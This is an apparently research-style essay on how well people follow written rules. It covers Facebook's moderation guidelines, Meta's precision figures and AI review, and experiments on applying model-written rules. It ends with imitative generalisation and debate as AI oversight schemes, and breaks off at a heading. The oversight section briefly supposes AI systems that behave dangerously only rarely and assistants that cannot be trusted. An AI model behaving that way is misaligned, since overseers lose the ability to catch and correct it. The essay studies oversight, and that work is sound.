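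The wording of the rules produced some strange results. At one time Facebook removed attacks on "women" but not on "women drivers", because drivers weren't a protected group. Miguel had to leave up a post saying that autistic people should be sterilised, because autism wasn't a protected characteristic, but he would have removed the same post about men. An auditor would have marked both decisions correct. Following the rules more closely can't fix mistakes like these, because the rules themselves cause them.

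Nahrgang and colleagues built the COMPARE dataset from the policies of 132 popular platforms. The largest platforms in it are the most likely to publish guidelines, and their guidelines tend to be the longest and most complex. Guidelines also seem to get longer when new regulation arrives, though the added text may satisfy a regulator without helping anyone decide about a post.

Larger communities seem to have longer rules even without a large company's lawyers. Mastodon is a social network of independently run communities, each with its own rules. *Federating Governance* (2026) reports that communities with more members tend to have more words in their rules (a rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match), more separate rules (0.33) and less readable text (−0.31). These correlations are modest, and weaker when size is measured by activity instead of membership. One suggested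 reason is that moderators write rules for all their members, including people who might cause trouble but haven't posted yet.

These are the rules that users see, and Facebook's were shorter than the ones its moderators used. They also can't show whether people apply longer rules less well, and Quint and colleagues found no less disagreement when they shortened Meta's rules.

### Rules that keep changing

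A rule can change without the guideline getting longer. In January 2019, for example, Facebook told moderators to consider recent romantic upheaval when judging posts that express hatred towards a gender. "I hate all men" still broke the rules, but a post saying the same thing after a break-up no longer did. A moderator who knew the old rule perfectly would now get the second post wrong.

Changes like this were frequent. Vice obtained a training presentation on hate speech with a list of revisions, which showed that Facebook had changed it more than 20 times in five months, or about once a week. Some revisions came within days of each other. Many were too small to require retraining, but others did require it, and the presentation covered only one area of policy.

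BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death* (2019) describes 18 leaked policy updates from 2018 and 2019. They usually arrived twice a month as presentations of 10 to 20 pages, or 240 to 480 pages a year. One update from December 2018 covered vomiting emojis, dead suicide bombers, cannibalism and dangerous viral challenges. In another, a rule on selling animals appeared among changes on eating disorders and self-harm, where it would be easy to miss.

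Moderators also had trouble telling which instruction was current. They received near-daily guidance on Workplace, an internal version of Facebook that ranked posts by engagement rather than date. During events such as the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers would tell moderators to remove a video and then, a few hours later, to leave it up. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed. Showing the newest instruction first would have been an easy improvement.

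Many of the changes filled gaps in the rules, but they often came too late. Facebook treated mocking a "premature" death differently from mocking other deaths, but didn't define "premature". When Senator John McCain died of a brain tumour at 81, moderators debated whether his death was premature, since he had outlived the average American man. Cognizant's managers didn't ask Facebook until after the televised funeral. A few months later, a new definition limited the term to deaths with external causes, such as accidents and murders.

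After the rapper XXXTentacion died in 2018, Cognizant told moderators to mark posts mocking him as cruel, and then Facebook told them to do the opposite because he was a violent criminal. The written exemption covered people convicted of violent crimes, but he had died awaiting trial. Moderators who followed Facebook's ruling therefore had to depart from the text and guess how far the ruling went. Some began allowing cruel jokes about murder in general as long as he was the punchline.

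Rule changes can also make the audit misleading. Suppose a change reverses the correct decision on certain posts, and 80% of moderators and 80% of auditors know about it. On those posts, both will apply the new rule 64% of the time and both will apply the old one 4% of the time. The score will be 68%. That includes the 4% of decisions that both got wrong, and it counts moderators as mistaken when they applied the new rule and the auditor applied the old one.

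Facebook (2018) rejected the accusation that it made policy haphazardly. Its experts discussed changes at a forum every two weeks, drawing on trends reviewers had noticed and on outside advice. But it admitted that one outdated training presentation, about a group it had since designated a hate organisation, had circulated in Myanmar. A careful process for deciding on changes doesn't ensure that reviewers hear about them.

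The moderators plausibly blame the changes, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. People who speak to journalists may be unhappier than their colleagues, and a Facebook spokesperson told Newton that their stories didn't reflect most contractors' experience. No published figures compare accuracy before and after an update. Facebook could have produced them from its audits by grouping errors on the affected posts by days since the change. A burst of errors that faded within a week would suggest slow communication, while errors that continued for months would suggest a bad rule.

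### Specialists and guided questions

The 2019 civil rights audit describes two pilots that changed how reviewers used the rules but not the rules themselves. In the first, some reviewers specialised in hate speech. Until then, Facebook had trained reviewers on all its policies, so each had to remember rules on everything from nudity to terrorism.

In the second, reviewers answered questions about a post before deciding what to do with it. With the ordinary software, they decided first and gave their reasons afterwards. That order encourages people to pick a reason that fits a decision they have already made, which Ruggeri and colleagues tried to prevent.

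According to the final audit report, which Facebook published in 2020, both pilots went well. After six months, the specialists made more accurate decisions and wrongly removed fewer posts. They preferred the arrangement, and fewer of them quit than usual at the same site. Reviewers found the guided questions more intuitive, and Facebook planned to use them for all suspected hate speech in North America before expanding further.

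The account of the pilots gives no accuracy figures, so the improvement could be anything from one percentage point to ten. It also leaves out how Facebook chose the participants. Vice had reported that moderators who did well received more hate speech cases, so the specialists may have been better from the start if they came from that group. Still, the result fits the idea that people do better with fewer rules to remember, even if the full guideline stays the same length. Facebook then decided to explore giving each reviewer a few related subjects, to limit how long anyone spent looking at the same kind of disturbing post.

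Some errors had little to do with remembering rules. The auditors were worried about Facebook removing posts that condemned hate speech, such as a photograph of racist graffiti with a caption criticising it. An investigation found that the review software didn't always show the caption next to the picture, so reviewers who knew the exception for condemnation could still miss that it applied. Facebook promised to display such context more clearly and to add a prompt asking whether the exception applied.

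Facebook later made the software highlight possible slurs, and moderators could click to see a definition and alternative meanings. This puts the relevant guidance alongside the post, as the annotation managers at Bloomberg recommended. Facebook planned to measure whether the change helped.

The auditors also wanted to remove an exception for humour, because reviewers had no clear way to decide what was funny. Facebook agreed, but kept a narrower exception for satire with a detailed definition. The definition is longer than the single word "humour" but may well be easier to apply consistently. Reviewers still have to judge whether the author intended to criticise something, so they will probably still disagree about some posts.

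### Fewer rules and fewer removals

In December 2024, The Hill's *Meta says harmless content is mistakenly taken down 'too often'* reported that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had admitted to removing too much. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would drop some of its rules, including restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes.

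Since then, Meta has published figures for what it calls precision, the share of removals that were correct. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a global measure. Social Media Today quoted the first results as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

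These figures are similar to Cognizant's 92% in 2019 but measure something different. Cognizant's score covered decisions to leave posts up as well as decisions to remove them, and it counted wrong reasons as errors. Precision covers only removals, whether by people or software, so it excludes violations that Meta missed. A company can raise its precision by removing only the most obvious cases.

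That may be part of what happened. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% since the effort began. Suppose 15 of every 100 removals were mistakes before the change and nine were afterwards. To cut mistakes by 75%, Meta would also have had to cut its removals by 58%. The real numbers could differ, since the 75% is for one country and the precision figures are global. But a large fall in mistakes doesn't require reviewers to have become much better at applying the rules.

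Meta dropped rules at the same time as it began using its automated systems more selectively, so the figures can't show how having fewer rules affected human reviewers. Dropping a rule also changes which removals count as mistakes. To test simplification, Meta could have randomly assigned reviewers to the old or new rules and compared their errors on posts that both versions treat the same way.

Error rates look very different depending on the denominator. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. That is consistent with nearly 10% of its removals being wrong, because it removed less than 1% of posts. Meta told the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions, that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The Board points out that even 99% accuracy would leave a million mistakes a day.

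The people who check Meta's removals also work from guidelines. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that they relabel a sample of removals, sometimes with two people per item and a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples. If that is right, a change in how reviewers applied the rules raised the measured rate by roughly half, with no change in what users saw.

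### Replacing reviewers with AI

The share of hate speech removed from Facebook that AI flagged before any user did rose from 24% in December 2017 to 89% in March 2020. But people still made most of the final decisions. AI decided only when a post closely matched something that reviewers had already removed or a common form of attack.

AI was doing about half of Meta's content review by mid-2026, according to an Axios report cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). That headline overstates the plan. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes the 90% as a share of the review workload for specific formats by the end of the year. No published figure seems to show whether Meta will reach that target.

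*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report from November in which an employee described "skeleton teams", some of them already cut by half or two-thirds. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees also said the AI struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

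If people misjudge 8% of posts, a 13% reduction in errors would mean the AI misjudges about 7%, a difference of only about one percentage point. The AI could also do worse in some languages while making fewer errors on average, so Meta and its employees may both be right.

A language model has a clear advantage over human moderators when rules change, because a company can give it the current text with every post. It wouldn't apply last month's version from memory or miss an update in a feed. But it would have had the same trouble as Cognizant's moderators with an undefined term like "premature death".

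The remaining reviewers will probably see a harder mix of posts, because AI can take the easy ones first. In the earlier example, moderators got 99% of easy posts right and 64% of the rest, or 92% overall. If AI took all the easy posts, the same people applying the same rules equally well would score 64%.

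## How well people apply rules written by a model

People wrote the guidelines that Facebook's moderators and the hospital coders used, but machine-learning systems can also produce rules or explanations for people to apply (model-written instructions). Some proposals for overseeing AI depend on these, including imitative generalisation, which would search for a text that helps people predict known data and then use that text on new cases. Researchers have tested people on such rules, but usually on only a few at a time, and often without checking whether people applied them.

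### The cost of longer and more complex rules

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the length and complexity of rule sets like those that some machine-learning systems produce. They wrote the rules by hand to control each feature. Participants used the rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens. Under one rule, an alien can have dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy when it's raining.

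Participants in this study picked an item for an alien, checked one the system had recommended, or worked out whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a recommendation right or wrong. They had no intuitions about what aliens eat to fall back on, so accuracy is a fairly good measure of how closely they followed the rules, apart from lucky guesses.

The table shows how much time each change added to a correct answer:

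| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more option in each rule's outcome | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

A concept is a combination of conditions, such as "rainy and grumpy", that several rules depend on. Adding concepts slowed people down the most. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The effect of repetition wasn't statistically significant. Lage and colleagues write that length had a significant effect only for meals, but the p-values in their table show a significant effect only for medicines. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine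 Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier report on this research, also found that extra lines and new concepts slowed people down much more than repetition did.

Participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skim past lines that didn't apply. The gap between concepts and lines therefore supports the idea that the number of rules a case triggers matters more than the total number of rules. Still, at a second per line, reading 500 rules would take more than eight minutes per case, so people would need a way to find the right rule without reading the rest.

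People were slower with named concepts than with combinations written out in full, which is surprising because definitions are supposed to save effort. Perhaps looking up a definition on another line takes longer than reading a long rule. People may have been slightly less accurate when the concepts were written out, but that difference could easily be chance. Lage and colleagues also cite a study in which concepts that people recognised sometimes made them faster, so familiar terms may be worth defining.

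None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Any loss from added length is probably small. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, someone who is right 90% of the time with two lines would lose at most about two percentage points with ten lines of medicine rules, or five with meal rules. Adding options to each rule may reduce accuracy. Going from two options to five would take the same person from 90% to about 86%, but this effect isn't significant after correcting for the number of tests.

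The conditions favoured accuracy, however. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and analysed only the 41% of recruits who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long. In pilot studies, asking people to hurry made them much less accurate. Facebook's moderators, who had under 30 seconds per post, were probably closer to the hurried participants. Lage and colleagues also cite a study in which people predicted a model's house-price estimates less accurately when they had a longer explanation of the model.

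### Tables, trees and lists

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared different ways of presenting the same rules for credit scoring. According to Lage and colleagues' summary, people were more accurate with decision tables than with the alternatives, and preferred them.

A table probably helps because the reader only has to find the right row. That advantage should shrink with each extra yes-or-no question, which doubles the number of rows in a full table. With a decision tree, the reader answers only the questions that matter for the case.

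Other comparisons have had different results. Lage and colleagues cite one in which users preferred trees to tables for games. In another, people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from a set of independent rules than from an ordered list, in which each rule applies only if the earlier ones didn't. An ordered list has more dependencies for the same number of lines because the reader must keep track of every rule above the relevant one.

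People have also sometimes found larger models easier to understand. One possible reason is that a very small tree can leave out things people know to be important, so it seems wrong even if it is simple to apply.

### Advice that people can ignore

*Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022) measured adherence directly, by recording whether each click was consistent with the instructions. Its method first finds a good strategy through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and then translates the strategy into English.

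In the first experiment, 42 people had to click circles on a screen in the right order. Half had an AI-generated flowchart, which they had to consult for each circle they considered clicking. For the other half, the researchers described the same strategy in two sentences, which covered the colours to click first, when to stop, and the colours to click next.

| Instructions | Consistent clicks | Time per round |
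| --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 68.8% | 31.6 seconds |
| Two sentences | 85.2% | 21.0 seconds |

The wording clearly mattered, since both groups had the same strategy to follow. Even with two sentences in front of them, people got about 15% of clicks wrong or missed them. They had no competing goal, and each round with a mistake cost them 20 cents of a $2 bonus. Most did better than the average, with a median of 92%, so a few people who misunderstood the instructions or didn't try probably account for many of the errors.

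The second experiment is closer to ordinary work because people could ignore the instructions. In one task they chose the cheapest of three mortgages after uncovering some of the interest rates. In the other they planned a road trip to any city with an airport, paying $10 to look up each hotel price. In both tasks, long-term costs varied most, so it was best to check those first, which people tend not to do on their own.

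Fifty-five people saw AI-generated advice above each problem. The advice was to start with the long-term interest rates or the most distant hotels, and the researchers introduced it as a near-optimal strategy. Another 54 people got no advice.

| | Without advice | With advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mortgage: clicks consistent with the strategy | 50.4% | 82.9% |
| Mortgage: chose the cheapest | 46.8% | 80.7% |
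| Road trip: clicks consistent with the strategy | 27.9% | 49.8% |
| Road trip: average score | 237 | 276 |

The advice helped a lot, but for the road trip, people who had it still departed from it about half the time. Assuming people either applied the advice perfectly or clicked like the group without it, they applied it about 66% of the time for mortgages and 30% for road trips. These are rough estimates, because many people probably followed the advice partway.

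The difference between the tasks may come from effort and cost. Uncovering an interest rate took one free click, while looking up a hotel meant typing a city's name and paying $10. People may also have a strong habit of planning routes from the beginning.

Becker and colleagues looked at the rounds in which people departed from the strategy. Averaged over the two tasks, people looked up nothing in 21% of these rounds and began with a short-term or medium-term cost in 48%. In the other 31% they started correctly and then strayed, usually on the second click. They probably hadn't forgotten the advice, because it was on the screen. Some may not have read it, and others presumably thought their own approach was better or wasn't worth changing.

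People often reject a rule that contradicts their default judgement, even when the rule is right. The advice didn't explain why long-term costs mattered most, and an explanation might have persuaded more people. Experience may have persuaded some of them, but the results don't show that it did. After finding the cheapest airport hotel, people checked distant hotels first much more often in the next round (75% against 23%), but those who found it were already the people most likely to look at airport hotels.

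The researchers compared several versions of the wording in pilot studies and kept the one that people followed most, so raw machine output would probably have done worse.

Practice is an alternative to giving people written rules. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built a tutor that taught a machine-discovered strategy by praising good moves and making people wait after bad ones. The benefits carried over to a harder task and lasted. This method relies on feedback about each mistake, as did the gated instruction that improved crowdworkers' labels of relations. It therefore needs cases with known right answers.

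### Rules about when to trust an AI

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tested rules about when to use another system's answer. People judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with an AI's prediction beside it. The AI and unaided people were both right about 79% of the time, so knowing when to trust the AI could make the pair more accurate than either alone.

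The researchers first collected answers from 25 people working with and without the AI. Their software looked for groups of images where people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group in a phrase, such as driving on a clear highway at night. Each of the ten resulting rules paired one of these phrases with a recommendation to use the AI's answer or ignore it.

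People learned each rule by judging an example, seeing whether they and the AI were right, and then reading the rule and browsing similar images. They went back over the ones they got wrong. In an earlier study by the same team, people had to work out such rules for themselves, and only half did so accurately.

A second task used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5 and seven rules. Each condition had about 50 people:

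| Condition | Traffic lights correct | Quiz questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after learning the rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, with the relevant rule also on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Relevant rule on screen, without the lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Learning the rules raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points but made no difference on the quiz. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the rules didn't help on the quiz because GPT-3.5's explanations, some of which included statements of uncertainty, already gave people enough information to decide whether to trust it.

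The traffic-light result is weaker evidence for the rules than it looks, because much of the gain could come from practice with the AI. Another group practised on examples with feedback but read no written rules, and scored 80.4%, only 2.2 points below the group that learned the rules. The margin of error on that difference is nearly four points. The groups also practised on different images.

Showing the relevant rule beside the case didn't help either, although it removes the need to search or remember. This is some evidence against the prediction about better search, but that prediction was mainly about long guidelines, and ten rules are fairly easy to remember. Showing the rules without the lessons may even have made people do worse on the quiz. Accuracy was five points lower, though the drop isn't significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and people took six seconds longer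 per question. They also used the AI's answer less often, which is a poor choice if their own accuracy is close to 53%.

The study measured how often people pressed a button to use the AI's answer, not whether they applied each rule. For traffic lights, the rate rose from 16.5% to 25.5% after the lessons, and to 66.5% when the rules also appeared on the screen. The 66.5% figure is hard to explain, because people who saw the rules on screen without the lessons pressed the button only 21.4% of the time. If it is correct, people relied on the AI far more without becoming more accurate.

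### Rules for spotting fakes

The instructions most like an annotation guideline come from *Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine and whether stories were the work of a person or an AI. A language model wrote the rules by a process of trial and error:

1. It read some labelled examples, with summaries of published research, and proposed hypotheses about what distinguished the categories.
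2. A model used each hypothesis to label more examples, which gave the hypothesis a score.
3. The model collected examples that the best hypotheses got wrong and wrote new ones to deal with them.
4. The software kept the highest-scoring hypotheses.

The researchers combined the results with hypotheses drawn from the research alone. They then gave people the three hypotheses from the final list whose removal most reduced a model's accuracy. For hotel reviews, the hypotheses were that honest reviews balance good and bad points, give details about when the guest stayed, and describe the room vividly. For the story task, they were that AI-written stories have elaborate description, correct grammar and a formal tone.

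| Task | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with three rules | Cases on which people reported using no rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews | 57.1% | 64.6% | 7.5% |
| AI-written stories | 58.9% | 73.1% | 3.9% |

Both improvements were statistically significant, though each group had only about 25 people after exclusions. A 14-point gain from three sentences is impressive, but the comparison group had no rules, so some of the gain could come from people reading more carefully when they have something to look for. Adding a group with three plausible but useless rules would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

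The adherence figures are also self-reported. Participants decided each case before ticking the rules they had used, so they could have picked a rule to fit their answer.

A model scored the hypotheses, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that people can use them. Accuracy sometimes fell even when a different model applied them. When GPT-4o-mini applied hypotheses written by Llama, another language model, accuracy on one set of stories was 57%, compared with 81% when Llama applied them. Liu and colleagues found much smaller losses in most of their comparisons, but a project should probably still test its rules on the people who will use them.

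Newer systems can produce hypotheses that are harder to use. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports that human-written stories more often have technical terms and political keywords within ten words of each other. A computer can easily count these, but a reader can't be expected to. Other hypotheses in the paper are more practical, such as that deceptive reviews use more words like "very" and "extremely".

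### Small rule sets and short sessions

These experiments are a long way from 43 pages on clothing:

| Study | Rules or instructions | Cases per person | Evidence of adherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lage and colleagues | 2 to 10 lines, or 4 lines and up to 5 concepts | 12 or 18 | Correct answers, with no default judgement to help |
| Becker and colleagues, first experiment | A flowchart or two sentences | 10 | Every click |
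| Becker and colleagues, second experiment | Two sentences per task | 8 per task | Every click |
| Mozannar and colleagues | 10 or 7 rules | 15 or 20 per condition | Use of the AI's answer only |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 rules | 14 | Participants' own reports |

Becker and colleagues' second experiment took about 18 minutes and Liu and colleagues' about 25, so participants had little time to get bored or start relying on habit. Except in Mozannar and colleagues' lessons, they generally had the rules in front of them and had little to remember. The results therefore show how well people apply a few rules under good conditions, but not how many rules a model could add before people started skipping them.

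Every task also had known answers, which let the researchers select good rules and measure the benefit. A rule that was accurate when tested can still go out of date. The rules for hotel reviews came from fakes written by crowdworkers, who presumably had never stayed at the hotel and found details hard to invent. A language model can easily add details such as a noisy street or a busy holiday weekend. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people tended to judge AI-written fake reviews real. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites a finding that AI-written misinformation tends to add detail and imitate personal feelings. People who still treat vivid detail as a sign of honesty could therefore do worse than people with no rule.

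The rules for stories may have aged too, since they describe the style of one 2024 model. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), which reviewed studies of several kinds of content, found that people on average still don't reliably beat chance at recognising AI's work. Good rules might still help, but somebody would need to keep updating them.

### Following a wrong rule

None of these studies deliberately gave people a false rule to see whether they would follow it, so the evidence on this is indirect.

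People got 27% of AI-written stories wrong and reported using no rule on only 4%, so on at least 23% of stories they used a rule and still gave the wrong answer. For hotel reviews the equivalent figure is at least 28%. In some of these errors the rule itself must have led to the wrong answer, as when a person writes formally and with perfect grammar. In others, people may have misapplied a good rule, but the published figures don't show how many errors were of each kind.

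Mozannar and colleagues' rules also have exceptions. When they tested how well their software found groups of images, they required the recommended action to be best for at least 80% of each group, so a rule could be wrong for up to a fifth of the cases it covered. An ideal user would notice the exceptions and ignore the rule in those cases. To measure how often people did this, researchers would need to report accuracy on those cases separately.

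Research suggests that people can trust machine advice too much. The survey on persuasion describes an experiment in which a language model tried to steer people towards wrong answers on trick questions, and they were significantly less accurate than a control group. Active persuasion is stronger pressure than a written rule, however. Lage and colleagues cite a study of software that advises doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, avoided the over-reliance but reduced trust. If written rules have the same effect, people might follow a text's mistakes more faithfully when it is longer and more thorough.

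People may well ignore good advice and follow bad advice in the same session if the bad advice fits better with what they already think. The mortgage and road-trip advice was correct but went against habit. People would more readily accept a false rule that sounds right, such as one linking vivid detail to honesty. This would be the worst combination for a project that uses model-written rules to correct people's intuitions, because people would reject the rules they most needed and accept errors they shared with the model.

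To test how well people apply a model's rules, an experiment could give participants ten rules for labelling cases, with one rule reversed for a random half of the participants. Some rules should match intuition and others contradict it. A third group should label the same cases without rules, to measure default judgement.

| | Rule agrees with intuition | Rule contradicts intuition |
| --- | --- | --- |
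| Rule is right | Following it proves little | Shows whether people accept correction |
| Rule is wrong | Shows whether people repeat an error they already believe | Shows whether people defer to the text against their own view |

Comparing the share of people who follow each kind of rule with the no-rule group would separate deference to the rule from agreement with it. Running the experiment with 10, 50 and 200 rules would also show whether people check a rule less carefully when it is one of many.

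## Oversight schemes that give people model-written instructions

In the experiments with model-written rules, people had at most about ten rules to apply. Some proposals for supervising AI would need much longer texts, because the text has to convey whatever a machine-learning system has learned from a large dataset. Christiano (2020) proposed one such scheme, later called imitative generalisation, in *Learning the prior*. Barnes (2021) explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation*, with a worked example about dogs. Neither post reports an experiment, and Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

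### How the scheme works

Suppose people want to sort photographs of dogs by breed. They know dogs in general but not the breeds, and nobody has a guide. They have a set of labelled photographs, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. Some of the huskies in the photographs they want to sort are on grass.

A neural network could learn from the labelled set what a husky looks like. It could equally learn that lots of white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky". Both ideas fit the labelled photographs, but the pixel rule fails on grass. People would find the pixel rule absurd even if they had never seen a husky, and imitative generalisation tries to use that judgement:

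1. Software proposes a text of labelling instructions, z. It might describe a husky as a big, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf, and go on to other breeds.
2. People judge how plausible z is on its face.
3. People use z to label some of the photographs whose breeds are already known, and say how likely each label is. A model learns to imitate these judgements, so that the software can score many texts without asking people about each one.
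4. The software searches for the text with the highest score.
5. People use the winning text to label a sample of the new photographs. A model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

The score in step 4 is:

score(z) = log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here prior(z) is how plausible people find the text z, x is a photograph, and y is its known label. P(y | x, z) is the probability people give that label when they use z. The sum, called the log-likelihood, is zero if people are certain of every correct label and becomes more negative as they do worse. Few people could state such probabilities directly, so Barnes suggests asking them to compare pairs of texts or pairs of labels.

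The pixel rule scores well on the sum but poorly on plausibility, so a sensible description of a husky should beat it. In step 5, the model only has to imitate how people label photographs similar to the ones it will label, so it never has to guess for itself what huskies look like away from snow.

Barnes is mainly concerned with questions that people can't answer but an AI system might, rather than with dog breeds, for which guides already exist. A system that learns from human answers could learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a better one. If z contained what the system had learned, people could use the text to answer the questions themselves. In Christiano's forecasting example, z might contain a few pages of assumptions, methods and estimates that fit past events. No forecaster would have to study the whole record of those events, because each judgement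 concerns a single case.

### What the score measures

P(y | x, z) is the probability people assign to y given x when they have the text z, whether or not they apply it. The search therefore scores each text on the judgements people make when they have it. Christiano suggests treating people as an ideal source of judgements while studying the optimisation problem, and dropping that assumption later. Without that assumption, the text the search selects can depend on how faithfully people apply each candidate.

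The table compares two made-up texts over 1,000 cases with known labels. It uses the same model of adherence as before, in which people who don't apply the text fall back on default judgement.

| | Short text | Long text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the true label if people always apply the text | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Log-likelihood | −105 | −30 |
| Adherence | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Probability of the true label under default judgement | 0.60 | 0.60 |
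| Probability of the true label as people use the text | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Log-likelihood | −139 | −196 |

The long text scores 75 points higher than the short text if people follow it fully, but 57 points lower with realistic lapses. With those lapses, more data would only strengthen the search's evidence for the short text, since the gap would be about 570 points over 10,000 cases. The long text scores higher only if people apply it more than about 73% of the time.

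(These totals assume that the imitating model learns one average probability from people who apply the text and people who don't. Scoring each person's answers separately gives −146 and −223, so the ranking is the same.)

Plausibility alone would limit length less. If people think each extra claim in the long text is 90% likely to be true, independently of the others, each one subtracts about 0.1 points, so the text could contain roughly 700 such claims before it lost its 75-point lead.

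People also have to read the text to judge its plausibility. The pixel rule fits the known photographs perfectly, so people can reject it only by judging it implausible. Nobody would miss it in a two-line text, but many people might miss it on page 200. When Rettig and Blom hid an odd instruction in a 347-word text, only 41% of people found it.

The search is working correctly when it picks the short text, because these people label these cases better with it. Most annotation projects rarely test whether a new rule helps, so a method that automatically favours usable instructions has an advantage over them.

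### Lost detail, copied lapses and new cases

The search will tend to drop rare rules, even correct ones. For example, a rule might affect one case in 1,000. On that case, people using their default judgement give the true label a probability of 0.10, and people applying the rule give it 0.95. If half of the people apply the rule, the average probability rises to 0.525, which adds 1.7 points to the score. But if the extra reading lowers the probability on each of the other 999 cases from 0.870 to 0.868, the score loses 2.3 points, so the search drops the rule.

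Losing detail about rare cases hardly matters for dog breeds, but in AI oversight those cases may be the important ones, because a system that behaves dangerously probably does so seldom. Lost detail also makes the scheme less competitive. Christiano wants its predictions to be about as good as those of a model that learns directly from the data. If people with the text reach 0.87 and such a model reaches 0.97, developers will be tempted to use the model.

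The imitating model in step 5 copies people's lapses as well as their successes. Random lapses do less damage than shared ones. If people give the correct label 82% of the time and their errors are scattered, the correct label is still the most likely one, so a model that always picks the most likely label can be more accurate than the people it imitates. But if 60% of people skip the same counterintuitive rule, the most likely label is wrong, and the model will pick it every time.

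Some lapses won't affect the score, because the skipped rule only matters on new cases. For example, if every husky in the known photographs is on snow, someone who associates huskies with snow could ignore the description, look for snow, and still label those huskies correctly. They would then miss huskies on grass in the new photographs. People might also get bored and follow the instructions less closely in the later labelling than during the search, when there are no known labels to check their work against.

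The people in this scheme also have only the text, while annotation teams usually have training and conversations about hard cases as well. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) discuss a published codebook on European politicians claiming credit for summit outcomes. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision. Independent coders who had only the released codebook reached about 0.43. Different coders may account for some of that gap, but Tai and Li reasonably suspect that the original team had conventions it never wrote down. If a model had written the instructions, there would be no original team to ask.

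### Splitting the text into parts

Barnes accepts that people might need an impractically long time to engage with all of z, and hopes that AI assistance can help. One method is amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with help from assistants that each handle a piece of it. Another is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Christiano imagines z as a library. The debaters would argue about what to predict for one case, assuming that everything in the library is true, and quote short passages to support their side.

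The judge would then read a few passages instead of thousands of pages. Debate might also catch forgotten exceptions, since a debater gains by quoting one that the other side left out. But debate still needs a judge who applies the quoted passage. In the mortgage and road-trip experiments, people often didn't follow two sentences of correct advice that were on the screen.

Splitting the library into passages helps more with labelling than with judging plausibility. To label one photograph, a person may need only the entries on similar breeds. The plausibility of the whole library depends on how its parts fit together, and a person who sees a few passages at a time could easily miss contradictions between passages that each seem reasonable. The assistant that selects the passages also has to be trustworthy. In a footnote, Barnes asks for an aligned model with enough time to read z and pull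 out the relevant parts, but much of the scheme's purpose is to help people get trustworthy models.

Also, z probably cannot be ordinary text. Replying to comments on his post, Christiano wrote that z would probably have to be about as large as the neural network it competes with and look a lot like the network's weights. He thought this seemed really hard and might only restate the original problem.

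Barnes's alternative is to make z a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as a note that one neuron detects dog ears. People could then use the outputs of the ear, tail and coat detectors without a verbal description of every pixel. But the scheme's safety depends on people checking the notes. A snow detector labelled "husky detector" would fit the known photographs just as well, so people would have to notice that ears, tails and fur had no influence on it.

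### Letting a model apply the text

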